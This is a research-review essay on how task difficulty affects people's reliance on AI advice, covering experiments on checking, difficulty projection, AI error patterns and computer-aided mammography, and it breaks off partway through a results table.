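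People accepted the AI's wrong answers much more often on difficult biographies. These were no longer than the easy ones, so extra reading can't explain the rise. Part of the rise would be expected without the AI, because people working alone also chose the same wrong profession more often when a biography was ambiguous. But the AI made this error more common at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

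Skipped checks seem most likely to explain the errors on the easiest biographies. Most people who read these texts without the AI knew the answer, so someone who accepted a wrong one probably hadn't read carefully or had trusted the AI over their own judgment. On the hardest biographies, even a careful reader could have missed the error.

Explanations reduced overreliance when the biographies were easy but lost this effect as difficulty increased, the opposite of the pattern in the mazes. Zhang and colleagues think that people can use an explanation to verify an answer only if they already have a good idea of the right answer. A reader who can't tell a physician from a surgeon isn't helped by seeing that the AI gave weight to the word "patients", whereas anyone can see a line crossing a maze wall.

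The evidence for this reversal is moderate. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong (a result that would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time), but not for how often they chose the correct profession. The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with answers given without AI. They found no significant difference between people with and without explanations.

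In terms of the checking rule, explanations in the maze studies kept d high and made c much smaller. In the biography study, c hardly changed with difficulty and d fell. The prediction that explanations help more on harder tasks can't fit both results.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people how much they had thought about the AI's prediction on the biographies it got wrong. The 91 people who answered reported about the same amount of thought for easy and hard biographies. This is some evidence against the idea that they gave up on hard ones, but people may not remember or recognise how carefully they checked.

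### Watching people check

Records of what people look at and click on can show checking more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Cao and Huang (2022) in which people looked at an AI's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with it more. If people skipped checks because a task was hard, one might expect them to look only briefly. However, people may spend the time they look at a recommendation either testing it or finding a reason to accept it.

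*Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, recorded how long people spent on different levels of information in the system, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited. In the first task, the researchers warned 33 people that the system could err. These people clicked about 58 times on average across three levels of information, compared with 42 times for the 28 people in the control group. But they spent less time there, about 231 seconds compared with 310, so the warning increased checking only when checking is measured by clicks.

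People also varied widely around these averages. On the level where people spent the most time, the control group averaged 234 seconds with a standard deviation of 185. The study compared instructions rather than levels of difficulty, so it can't show whether harder tasks reduce checking. An experiment that kept the same kind of records and used the maze design could show this. It would also need to measure how many errors people find when they have to check every answer, which gives the value of d. Any overreliance that missed errors can't explain would then come from skipped checks.

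Saving effort explains reliance on advice much better in the maze tasks than in the crowd-counting experiments, where people guessed before they saw the advice. Accepting the advice could save them only the work of looking again and counting more carefully, yet they still gave it more weight on the harder photographs.

### How much to think

People can glance at an answer, work through part of it or solve the whole problem, but the checking rule treats a check as something they either do or don't do. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use a mathematical model in which thinking takes mental effort and a person chooses how much to think. The machine gives the person accurate but sometimes incomplete information without any mental effort on their part.

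For a yes-or-no decision, let μ be the probability that the right answer is yes, as the person sees it before thinking further, and let λ be the cost of attention relative to the value of a right answer. Boyacı and colleagues' *Electronic Companion*, a supplement with the proofs, gives the overall chance that the person answers yes:

p = μ / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

If the result is 1 or more, the person says yes without thinking further, and if it is 0 or less, they likewise say no. Rearranging the formula shows that they think only when μ lies between 1 / (1 + e^(1/λ)) and e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)). That range is 12 to 88 per cent when λ is 0.5, and 27 to 73 per cent when λ is 1. The more effort thinking takes, the more unsure people need to be before it is worth starting.

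If λ rises with difficulty, the model makes the same prediction as the cost-benefit account. People who start from an AI's answer they believe is 80 per cent reliable accept it without further thought once λ exceeds about 0.7. If they believe it is only 60 per cent reliable, they keep thinking until λ reaches about 2.5. As in the checking rule, expecting more errors can offset a higher λ.

But *Human and machine* also reports that, in its model, the machine's input can make people think more when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. The input always improves overall accuracy but may increase some kinds of error, such as false positives.

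For example, a busy doctor with a λ of 1 might think a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease. That is below 27 per cent, so the doctor rules the disease out without further thought. A program then reports an accurate but incomplete finding that raises the chance to 50 per cent. Thinking is now worthwhile, and the formula implies that the doctor will be right about 73 per cent of the time for patients like this one, instead of 50 per cent. But the doctor will also diagnose the disease in about 27 per cent of those who don't have it, a mistake the doctor never made when always ruling the disease out.

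This model assumes that the AI is never wrong, so it doesn't directly explain why people accept wrong advice. But it does show that having an AI doesn't necessarily make people think less, even if they try to save effort. That depends on whether the AI's information leaves them more or less certain than before.

### Checking in medicine

A right answer is worth much more in medicine than in a maze, so the checking rule predicts that clinicians will check even when it takes considerable effort. They still accept many wrong answers. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

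High stakes may not be enough to make clinicians check an AI's advice if they think errors are very rare. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect check adds only one right answer in a hundred. A clinician who sees dozens of such readings a day may reasonably stop examining each one closely. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish this from examining each reading and agreeing with the AI.

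*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns clinicians about prescribing mistakes. Participants made omission errors, missing a mistake because the software gave no alert, and commission errors, following an incorrect alert. Checking is harder to start without an alert, because nothing on the screen points to a problem and the clinician has to review the whole prescription. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes, so ignoring the software would not have been a good solution.

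The researchers expected both kinds of error to become more common when tasks were more complex or were interrupted, but neither complexity nor interruptions made a difference. The result for complexity counts against the cost-benefit account if complexity made the software's advice harder to check. But a prescribing task can become more complex, by involving more drugs or more facts about the patient, without any one alert taking longer to check.

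They conclude that clinicians need to be able to tell when the software is right, and that attempts to help them do so, including ones focused on verification, have had little success. If people relied too much on the software mainly because they didn't bother to check it, getting them to verify should help more than it has. The attempts may have failed because they asked for more checking without making errors easier to find.

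Later clinical evidence often concerns language models, whose answers can take longer to check than a single alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias (a tendency to favour a computer's suggestions over conflicting evidence) in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Heudel and colleagues report that this bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the software encourages people to accept its answer by default. Time pressure makes it harder to spare time for a check, while ambiguity mostly makes a check less likely to find anything.

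The same article describes a study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work on challenging eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and rated the work as less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. The AI did save them effort, but they may not have knowingly traded accuracy for ease, because they thought their answers had become more reliable.

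## Do people expect AI to struggle where they do?

People usually can't tell how hard a task is for an AI, so they may assume that what is hard for people is hard for the AI too. This is called difficulty projection. It seems to give people a reason to rely less on an AI for hard tasks, since they would expect worse advice. Yet in the crowd-counting experiments, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight on the harder photographs.

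Both can be true if people expect AI performance to fall as tasks get harder, but more slowly than human performance. The most direct evidence comes from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), in which people predicted how ChatGPT would do on school maths problems.

### Failing easy tasks and passing hard ones

Dreyfuss and Raux start from the ability model, in which people judge a performer in some field, such as maths, by a single level of ability. In this model, a more able performer is more likely to succeed at any task, and every performer is less likely to succeed at a harder one. The model comes from item response theory, the statistics that testing agencies use to estimate both pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers.

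In this model, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. A strong AI solves 99 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak AI solves 90 per cent and 20 per cent. The table shows what someone should conclude from a single result.

| Result | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
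|---|---|---|
| None seen yet | 50% | 40% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 24% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 52% | 41% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

Failing an easy task is much stronger evidence about an AI's ability than succeeding at one, because strong AIs almost never fail easy tasks and even weak AIs nearly always succeed at them.

(The paper's formal condition for failures has its inequality the wrong way round. As printed, it would make failing a hard task the stronger sign of low ability, which contradicts both the paper's explanation and the testing models it cites.)

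Difficulty projection enters through a second formula:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection. Someone with a λ of 0 correctly judges how hard each task is for the AI, and someone with a λ of 1 judges the AI's difficulty only by how hard the task is for people. If a problem has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 will think its difficulty for the AI is 50.

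The ability model works well for judging other people, since somebody who can't add is unlikely to be good at algebra. It is misleading when problems that people find easy aren't especially easy for the AI, because the AI may fail one of them without being weak overall.

### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans as the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

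ChatGPT got 82 per cent of the problems right, compared with 67 per cent for people. It failed roughly one problem in five regardless of how hard people found them, so it did worse than people on the easiest problems and much better on the hardest. Dreyfuss and Raux needed a case in which human difficulty was a poor guide to the AI's performance, to test whether people would use it as a guide anyway. The model is long out of date, and they don't claim that its results describe later models.

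In the main experiment, each participant answered ten problems. After each answer, 911 participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that ChatGPT had got the problem right, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions did not mention difficulty.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. On average, they gave it about a 90 per cent chance of solving the easiest problems and 65 per cent for the hardest. They overestimated its performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

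In a second task, participants predicted how ChatGPT or a person would do on one very hard problem, saw how the same performer had done on a different problem, and predicted again. As the ability model implies, they lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. For ChatGPT, the estimated difference was about 5 percentage points for failures and about 13 points for successes. The difference for failures was about half as large for ChatGPT as for a person.

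### Why people may still defer more on hard problems

People can expect an AI to do worse on hard problems and still have more reason to defer to it there, because they expect a person's performance to fall even more. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, participants' expectations fell by about 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for a random person. If a problem is 50 points harder, the expected success rate falls by 16 points for ChatGPT and 32.5 points for the person, so ChatGPT's expected lead grows by 16.5 points.

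The lead that participants expected ChatGPT to have over a person also grows with difficulty when measured by the ratio of their error rates. On the easiest problems, participants expected a person to fail about 15 per cent of the time and ChatGPT about 10 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. On the hardest, they expected failure rates of about 70 and 35 per cent, a ratio of 2.

ChatGPT's real lead grew even faster. The paper reports a slope of −0.001 for ChatGPT's actual results. That figure almost certainly comes from scoring each answer as 0 or 1 while measuring difficulty in percentage points, because 414 problems could not give an estimate that precise if both were in percentage points. In the units used for the −0.32 slope for beliefs, it is about −0.1. ChatGPT's success rate therefore fell by roughly 5 points when human difficulty rose by 50, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.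 People's success rate falls by 50 points over the same range by definition, so ChatGPT's real lead grew by about 45 points.

Difficulty projection therefore gave participants less extra reason to defer to ChatGPT on hard problems. If they had known that its accuracy was nearly the same on easy and hard problems, they would have expected its lead over people to grow by about 27 points instead of 16.5. The rest of the gap between the expected and actual growth comes from their beliefs about other people, whom they underrated on easy problems and overrated on hard ones.

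But participants compared ChatGPT with a random person, whereas someone deciding whether to take its advice has to compare ChatGPT with themselves. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to do better even on the easiest problems, so anyone who saw themselves as typical would have followed its advice at every level of difficulty. ChatGPT's growing lead on harder problems changes the decision only for people who think they are somewhat better than average. For example, someone who puts their own chances of being right 10 points above a random person's at every level would expect to beat ChatGPT on the easiest problems (95 per cent to 90) and lose to it on the hardest (40 per cent to 65).

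*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from January 2023 in which 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person.

A third of the participants never learned anyone's real score. On average, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they had, and another person to get 0.8 more. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they also predicted a lower score for another person, but about the same score for the AI as when they thought they had done well. They therefore expected the AI to beat them by the most on the sets they thought had gone worst.

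This fits greater reliance on harder tasks better than the maths results do, because here people hardly expected the AI to struggle. A weakness is that the pattern mixes differences between sets with differences between people. A participant who is bad at trivia will report low scores throughout, and may be right that an AI knows more. The results also concern expected scores, and participants never had to choose whether to use the AI's answers.

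### Do people think of an AI as a very able person?

As problems got harder, expectations fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. This may be because people only partly project human difficulty onto an AI. Or they may project it fully but believe that the AI is very good at maths and so, like a gifted pupil, would struggle only with the hardest problems.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took the 10% of participants most optimistic about the random person and compared their expectations of that person with all participants' expectations of ChatGPT. The slopes were nearly the same, at −0.35 and −0.32, which suggests that people saw ChatGPT as something like an able person. However, selecting participants for high ratings favors those who gave high ratings even to hard problems, which alone would make the slope shallower.

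Kelly and colleagues compared the two possibilities more formally by testing which statistical model best predicted participants' next estimates. In the first model, participants think that the questions they find hard are also hard for other performers, who may be more or less able than they are. In the second, participants judge both the other performer's ability and how hard the questions are for that performer separately from their own. The first model better predicted participants' estimates of other people. The second was slightly better at predicting their estimates of the AI, which is evidence against the idea that people fully project their own sense of difficulty onto it.

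The two studies tested different subjects, maths and trivia, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hard maths problems take more steps, and people may imagine an AI losing track of the steps as they do. Hard trivia questions are about obscure facts, and people have less reason to think a computer would find an obscure fact harder to store than a famous one.

Kelly and colleagues did find support for another part of the ability model, that people judge an AI by a single general ability. Participants expected an AI's results in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the actual results of the AIs and people in the study had similar patterns. When participants with feedback learned that an AI was less accurate than they had thought, they lowered their estimates in all four topics, including two where they had underrated it. The single ability is only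 an approximation, since a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better.

### Using the AI for everything or for nothing

People who judge an AI by a single ability may use it for the wrong tasks. If they see it beat people at hard problems, they will conclude that it is more able than people and should beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI settles on using it for both of two kinds of task or for neither, even if the AI is better at one and people are better at the other.

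An experiment tested this with 117 people and two sets of maths problems. People solved 78 per cent of the grade-school problems and 23 per cent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. Each participant assigned each of 60 problems, half from each set, to a person or the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had solved it. At the end, they chose a person or the AI to do ten more problems of each kind.

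For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a "black box" with no human features. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people would be less inclined to expect the black box to struggle with the same tasks humans do.

At the end, 34 per cent of those who saw Morgan chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the black box. Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent of the black box group. Giving the AI all 20 problems would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from dividing them correctly.

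Most participants divided the work correctly even with the human-like AI, which they would not have done if they had fully projected human difficulty onto it. But they had an unusually good chance to learn, because the problems came in two colours with their school level stated, and participants could see up to 30 of the AI's results on each kind.

The evidence that the black box led to better choices is also weaker than the evidence that it reduced use of the AI for everything. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants again chose the black box for both kinds of problem, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they added the school levels and ran the experiment again with the 117. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in how many used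 the AI for everything remained after the analysis accounted for this.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment on a related form of projection, using a chatbot that answers parents' questions but sometimes misunderstood them and gave advice on something else. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. In one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. In the other group, they were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the first group and 39 per cent of the second asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles. Within three weeks, only 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6) had used it.

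They don't call projection an error in itself. Someone who knows little about an AI may do well to start from what they know about people, and will then learn faster than someone who treats every task as a separate case. Projection misleads them less when the tasks that are hard for AI are also the ones that are hard for people.

### How people rate an AI that fails on easy tasks

If people use the ability model, an AI that makes errors on easy tasks should lose more of their trust than one that makes as many errors on hard tasks. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 225 people and a simulated program that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. A sentence asking for "lots of pockets and a hood" is easy to sort, while one about buying "a new cheap one" is hard because it could describe either.

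Three versions of the program were each right 73 per cent of the time. They differed only in whether they made their mistakes on easy sentences, difficult ones or ones that nobody could sort. People judged the program least accurate when it got easy sentences wrong, and most accurate when it got the ones nobody could sort wrong.

People may simply have counted the mistakes they saw, without drawing conclusions about the program's ability. Papenmeier and colleagues expected people to notice fewer mistakes on harder sentences, and someone who can't tell what a sentence is about can't know that the program got it wrong. But in the maths experiment, participants were told whether each answer was right, so they must have treated easy and hard failures differently for some other reason.

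Participants' failure to notice the AI's mistakes is also a less likely explanation for the results of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025). In the first experiment, 33 participants saw image sequences of people near railway tracks, with and without the highlights of a simulated AI that was supposed to mark every person. The two versions appeared side by side, and participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI marked everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view.

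Missing anyone therefore lowered the rating by about 29 points, and missing someone in plain view lowered it by only about 12 more. Some of those 12 points may reflect how much danger the person was in rather than how easy they were to see, because the people in plain view tended to be closer to the train. Participants gave much lower ratings when the AI missed someone in danger, although Müller had told them that the AI couldn't judge danger.

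### Do people stop using it?

A lower rating affects reliance only if people act on it. Müller cites experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. For some people the aid made errors on easy trials, and for others only on difficult ones. Those who had seen errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also performed worse overall. They had applied what they learned from easy trials to difficult ones, as the ability model predicts.

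A larger and more recent experiment did not find this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. A computer picked a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so they had a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

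People bid less for the tool after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but a difference that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 16 per cent of the time. The results make an effect of difficulty of more than about 4 cents unlikely, but they don't rule out one of 2 or 3 cents, which is about how much bids fell with two additional errors.

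The kind of error did affect what people said about AI. Those who had seen easy errors thought AI was somewhat less useful after the bidding than they had before it. That result is only just significant (p of about 0.04, again on a one-sided test).

### Why beliefs and bids might differ

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care whether they can tell where a tool will fail, as well as whether it fails where they would expect. A tool that fails on simple diagrams is odd but still predictable. People rely on calculators without expecting them to be good at anything but arithmetic.

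If participants did learn where the tool failed, the average bid might not show it, because they bid on a mixture of simple, middling and complex diagrams. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for the complex ones, with little change in the average. Comparing bids on simple diagrams with bids on complex ones would show whether this happened.

The opinion questions were also about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", while the bids were for one tool whose record people had just seen, along with a summary of how often it failed. Papenmeier's participants had to estimate the program's accuracy themselves, so mistakes on easy tasks could distort their estimates more.

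Anthis and colleagues could also easily have missed an effect on beliefs as large as the one Dreyfuss and Raux found in their maths experiment. There, a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. In Anthis and colleagues' design, with 50 cents at stake, a 5-point change is worth 2.5 cents, and they chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

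The experiments also differed in whether participants could do the task without the AI. Those who didn't use the diagram tool gave up the chance of a reward, because they couldn't draw the diagram themselves. In the target search, people who distrusted the aid could rely on their own judgement. A modest loss of trust is more likely to change what people do when they have another way to complete the task.

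## What happens when the AI is also worse on hard tasks?

AI systems tend to make more mistakes on tasks that people find harder, but the correlation is weak, and on some tasks it is almost absent. Even where it holds, deferring to the AI on hard tasks does harm only if the AI is less accurate on them than the person is.

### Language models and human difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models from OpenAI, Meta and the research collaboration BigScience, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and edited information such as a conference timetable. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought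 the average person was to get it wrong. These expectations may differ from how often people actually fail.

Nearly all the models made more errors as questions got harder, but almost none were free of errors even on the easiest questions. The one exception was in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Some models could add 50-digit numbers but failed to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got even 60 per cent of the easiest questions right.

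The newer models also gave fewer non-answers. Early models often produced text that didn't address the question, so readers could see that the model had failed. Models trained to follow instructions mostly gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and they rarely became more likely to decline as the questions got harder.

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, except on easy addition problems and many anagrams, where answers are simple to check. They could tell which questions were hard but did not reject answers to those questions more often. Because judging the answers was their whole task, this result probably reflects how well people spot errors more than whether they bother to look for them.

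These models are now old, and the study left out models that use more sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but they call these examples anecdotal, and those models are also out of date.

Newer studies compare human and AI difficulty item by item. *RIDE* (2025) compares difficulty ratings from a training site for maths competitions with language models' accuracy on the same problems. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.51 in one analysis and 0.25 in another. If we ignore ties, the first figure means that in about 76 per cent of pairs of problems, the one that people rate as harder is also the one that models fail more often. The second figure means this happens in about 62 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

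The link is about as weak in school exams. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 between models' and pupils' success on one set of reading questions, and weaker correlations on other sets. Neither model size nor model family had a clear effect, so the results give little sign that larger models fail in more human ways.

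When grading pupils' short answers, AI may not do worse on the answers that humans find hard to grade. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that disagreement between human graders did not reliably predict where language models graded badly. But the estimate is very uncertain, and graders may disagree because the marking rules are vague rather than because the question is hard.

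Questions could rank in the same order of difficulty for an AI and for people, and the AI could still be more accurate on every one. So none of these correlations shows whether a person should defer to the AI.

### Long software tasks and unfamiliar games

In software, for example, AI clearly does worse on tasks that take people longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI is predicted to complete with a given reliability. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

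METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a factor of about two-thirds, so the model would succeed on about 92 per cent of four-minute tasks and 28 per cent of tasks that take 24 working hours.

Newer figures are higher. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, puts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, though a correction by METR in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR had put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

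A long task isn't necessarily difficult, since it may consist of hundreds of simple steps that an expert nearly always gets right. A programmer has good reason to expect more errors from the AI on a long job, but the AI's time horizon doesn't show whether the programmer would do better. Giving an AI a five-hour job that it fails half the time may also be sensible if checking the result takes ten minutes.

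The gap between people and AI was much wider at first on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored under 1 per cent. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses features OpenAI designed. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

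A task's difficulty for an AI can thus change a great deal while its difficulty for people stays the same. The games were no easier for people in September than in March, and on a single day GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. What someone has learned from experience about which tasks an AI fails at could be badly out of date within months.

The games are also an unusual sample, since ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't. The claim that people can solve all of them doesn't mean that everyone finds them easy. For the previous version of the test, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task, and a task qualified if at least two of them solved it, so a task that eight out of ten people failed could have qualified.

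### What it costs to defer to the wrong AI

Suppose someone gets 50 per cent of hard items right. If an AI gets 80 per cent of them right, deferring to it raises the person's accuracy on those items by 30 percentage points. If the AI gets only 35 per cent right, deferring lowers their accuracy by 15 points. The items feel equally hard to the person in both cases.

The table shows the person's overall accuracy if half of the items are hard and the AI gets 95 per cent of the easy ones right.

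| What the person does | AI right on 80% of hard items | AI right on 35% of hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 70% | 70% |
| Always defers | 87.5% | 65% |
| Defers only on hard items | 85% | 62.5% |
| Defers only on easy items | 72.5% | 72.5% |

With the weaker AI, deferring only on hard items is worse than any of the other policies, including always deferring, because the person ignores the AI on easy items, where it does better than they do, and follows it on hard items, where it does worse.

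The AI's accuracy fell on hard items in both columns, from 95 per cent to 80 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other. Someone who assumes that hard items are also hard for the AI (difficulty projection) would be correct in both cases but still wouldn't know whether to defer.

### Looking for sick people on a map

Only a few experiments have made a task harder for both people and the AI. In one of them, *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), people searched a map of 2,000 social media posts from a fictional city and tagged those that mentioned symptoms of an epidemic. About 36 per cent of the posts were about illness on the easy map, and about 9 per cent on the hard map.

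Participants had up to ten minutes to tag posts, which they could read by moving the mouse over them. Once someone had tagged three posts, an AI suggested ten more that seemed similar, and it updated the suggestions after each new tag. The analysis covered 392 people, 85 of whom worked without the AI. Among those 85, the median person tagged 70 posts on the easy map and 50 on the hard one.

The AI's suggestions were less accurate on the hard map, yet people used them more. They acted on 57 per cent of the batches of suggestions there and 50 per cent on the easy map. Of the suggestions they accepted, 2.97 per cent were irrelevant on the hard map and 1.45 per cent on the easy one. Ha and colleagues conclude that people overrelied on the AI when the task was hard.

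This conclusion depends on an unusual definition of overreliance, as the share of accepted suggestions that were wrong instead of the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Overreliance defined this way rises whenever the AI makes more mistakes, even if people judge each suggestion just as well as before.

Suppose people accept half of the relevant suggestions and 3 per cent of the irrelevant ones on both maps. If 80 per cent of suggestions are relevant on the easy map, about 1.5 per cent of the accepted ones will be irrelevant. If only 67 per cent are relevant on the hard map, the figure will be about 2.9 per cent. A moderate drop in the AI's accuracy could therefore produce the whole difference between the maps.

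The 57 per cent is also hard to interpret. Under the formula Ha and colleagues published, a batch counts as used if the person did anything with one of its suggestions, including reporting it as irrelevant, so some of the extra use on the hard map may have been people rejecting bad suggestions.

Using the AI more on the hard map was probably still sensible. Only 9 in 100 posts there were relevant, so a suggestion that was right half the time would be more than five times as likely to be relevant as a post picked at random. On the easy map, even a perfect suggestion would be less than three times as likely. People could also search for words such as "fever", which is better than picking at random. But checking a suggestion took only a moment, and over both maps together, people with the AI found more relevant posts than people without it.

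Greater trust does not seem to explain why participants with the hard map used the AI more. They reported trusting it slightly less than other participants did, though the evidence is weak. The researchers had predicted the opposite but tested only for the direction they found, which halved the p-value from about 0.08 to 0.04.

The study shows that people will use an AI more on a hard task even when its suggestions are worse. But the AI probably never became worse than their own search, so the study doesn't show that they did worse by relying on it.

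### Cancers that the computer missed

Some of the best evidence on cases that are hard for both people and the AI comes from a British trial of a computer program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty clinicians, most of them radiologists, examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them from patients with cancer, once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference.

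Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for effects that the average might hide. They classed 15 cancers as difficult because at least half of the clinicians missed them when working without the computer's marks. The other 45 were classed as easier. The computer had correctly marked 82 per cent of the easier cancers but only 27 per cent of the difficult ones, so it failed on most of the cancers that clinicians also tended to miss.

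With the computer's help, the 44 less skilled clinicians found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Over all the decisions in each group, that is roughly 32 more cancers found by the first group and 13 more missed by the second. The second total is smaller, despite the much larger effect per decision, because fewer decisions were affected.

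The loss among the best clinicians may be partly due to how Povyakalo and colleagues chose them. They picked the six for their results without the computer, so some of that group's advantage was probably luck that would not carry over to another reading. Without the computer's marks, the six found 40 per cent of the difficult cancers and the others found 29 per cent. With the marks, the six found about 26 per cent. If their whole advantage had been luck, they would have dropped to about 29 per cent on another reading even without the marks.

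Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck had much effect, because the clinicians' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), and the skill score is calculated partly from that share. The researchers also chose the boundary between the two groups after seeing where the computer seemed to help or hurt, which tends to exaggerate both effects. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

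If missing marks misled the clinicians, the harm should also have been concentrated on the cancers the computer missed. Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at the cancers the computer marked and those it missed, and found no significant effect on either.

An earlier experiment, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), tested the effect of missing marks more directly. It used 60 mammograms, including 30 with cancer that were chosen so that the computer had missed 20 of them. Twenty clinicians read the mammograms with the computer's marks and 19 others read them without. The table shows the share of cancers that each group referred for further tests.

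| What the computer had done | With marks | Without marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
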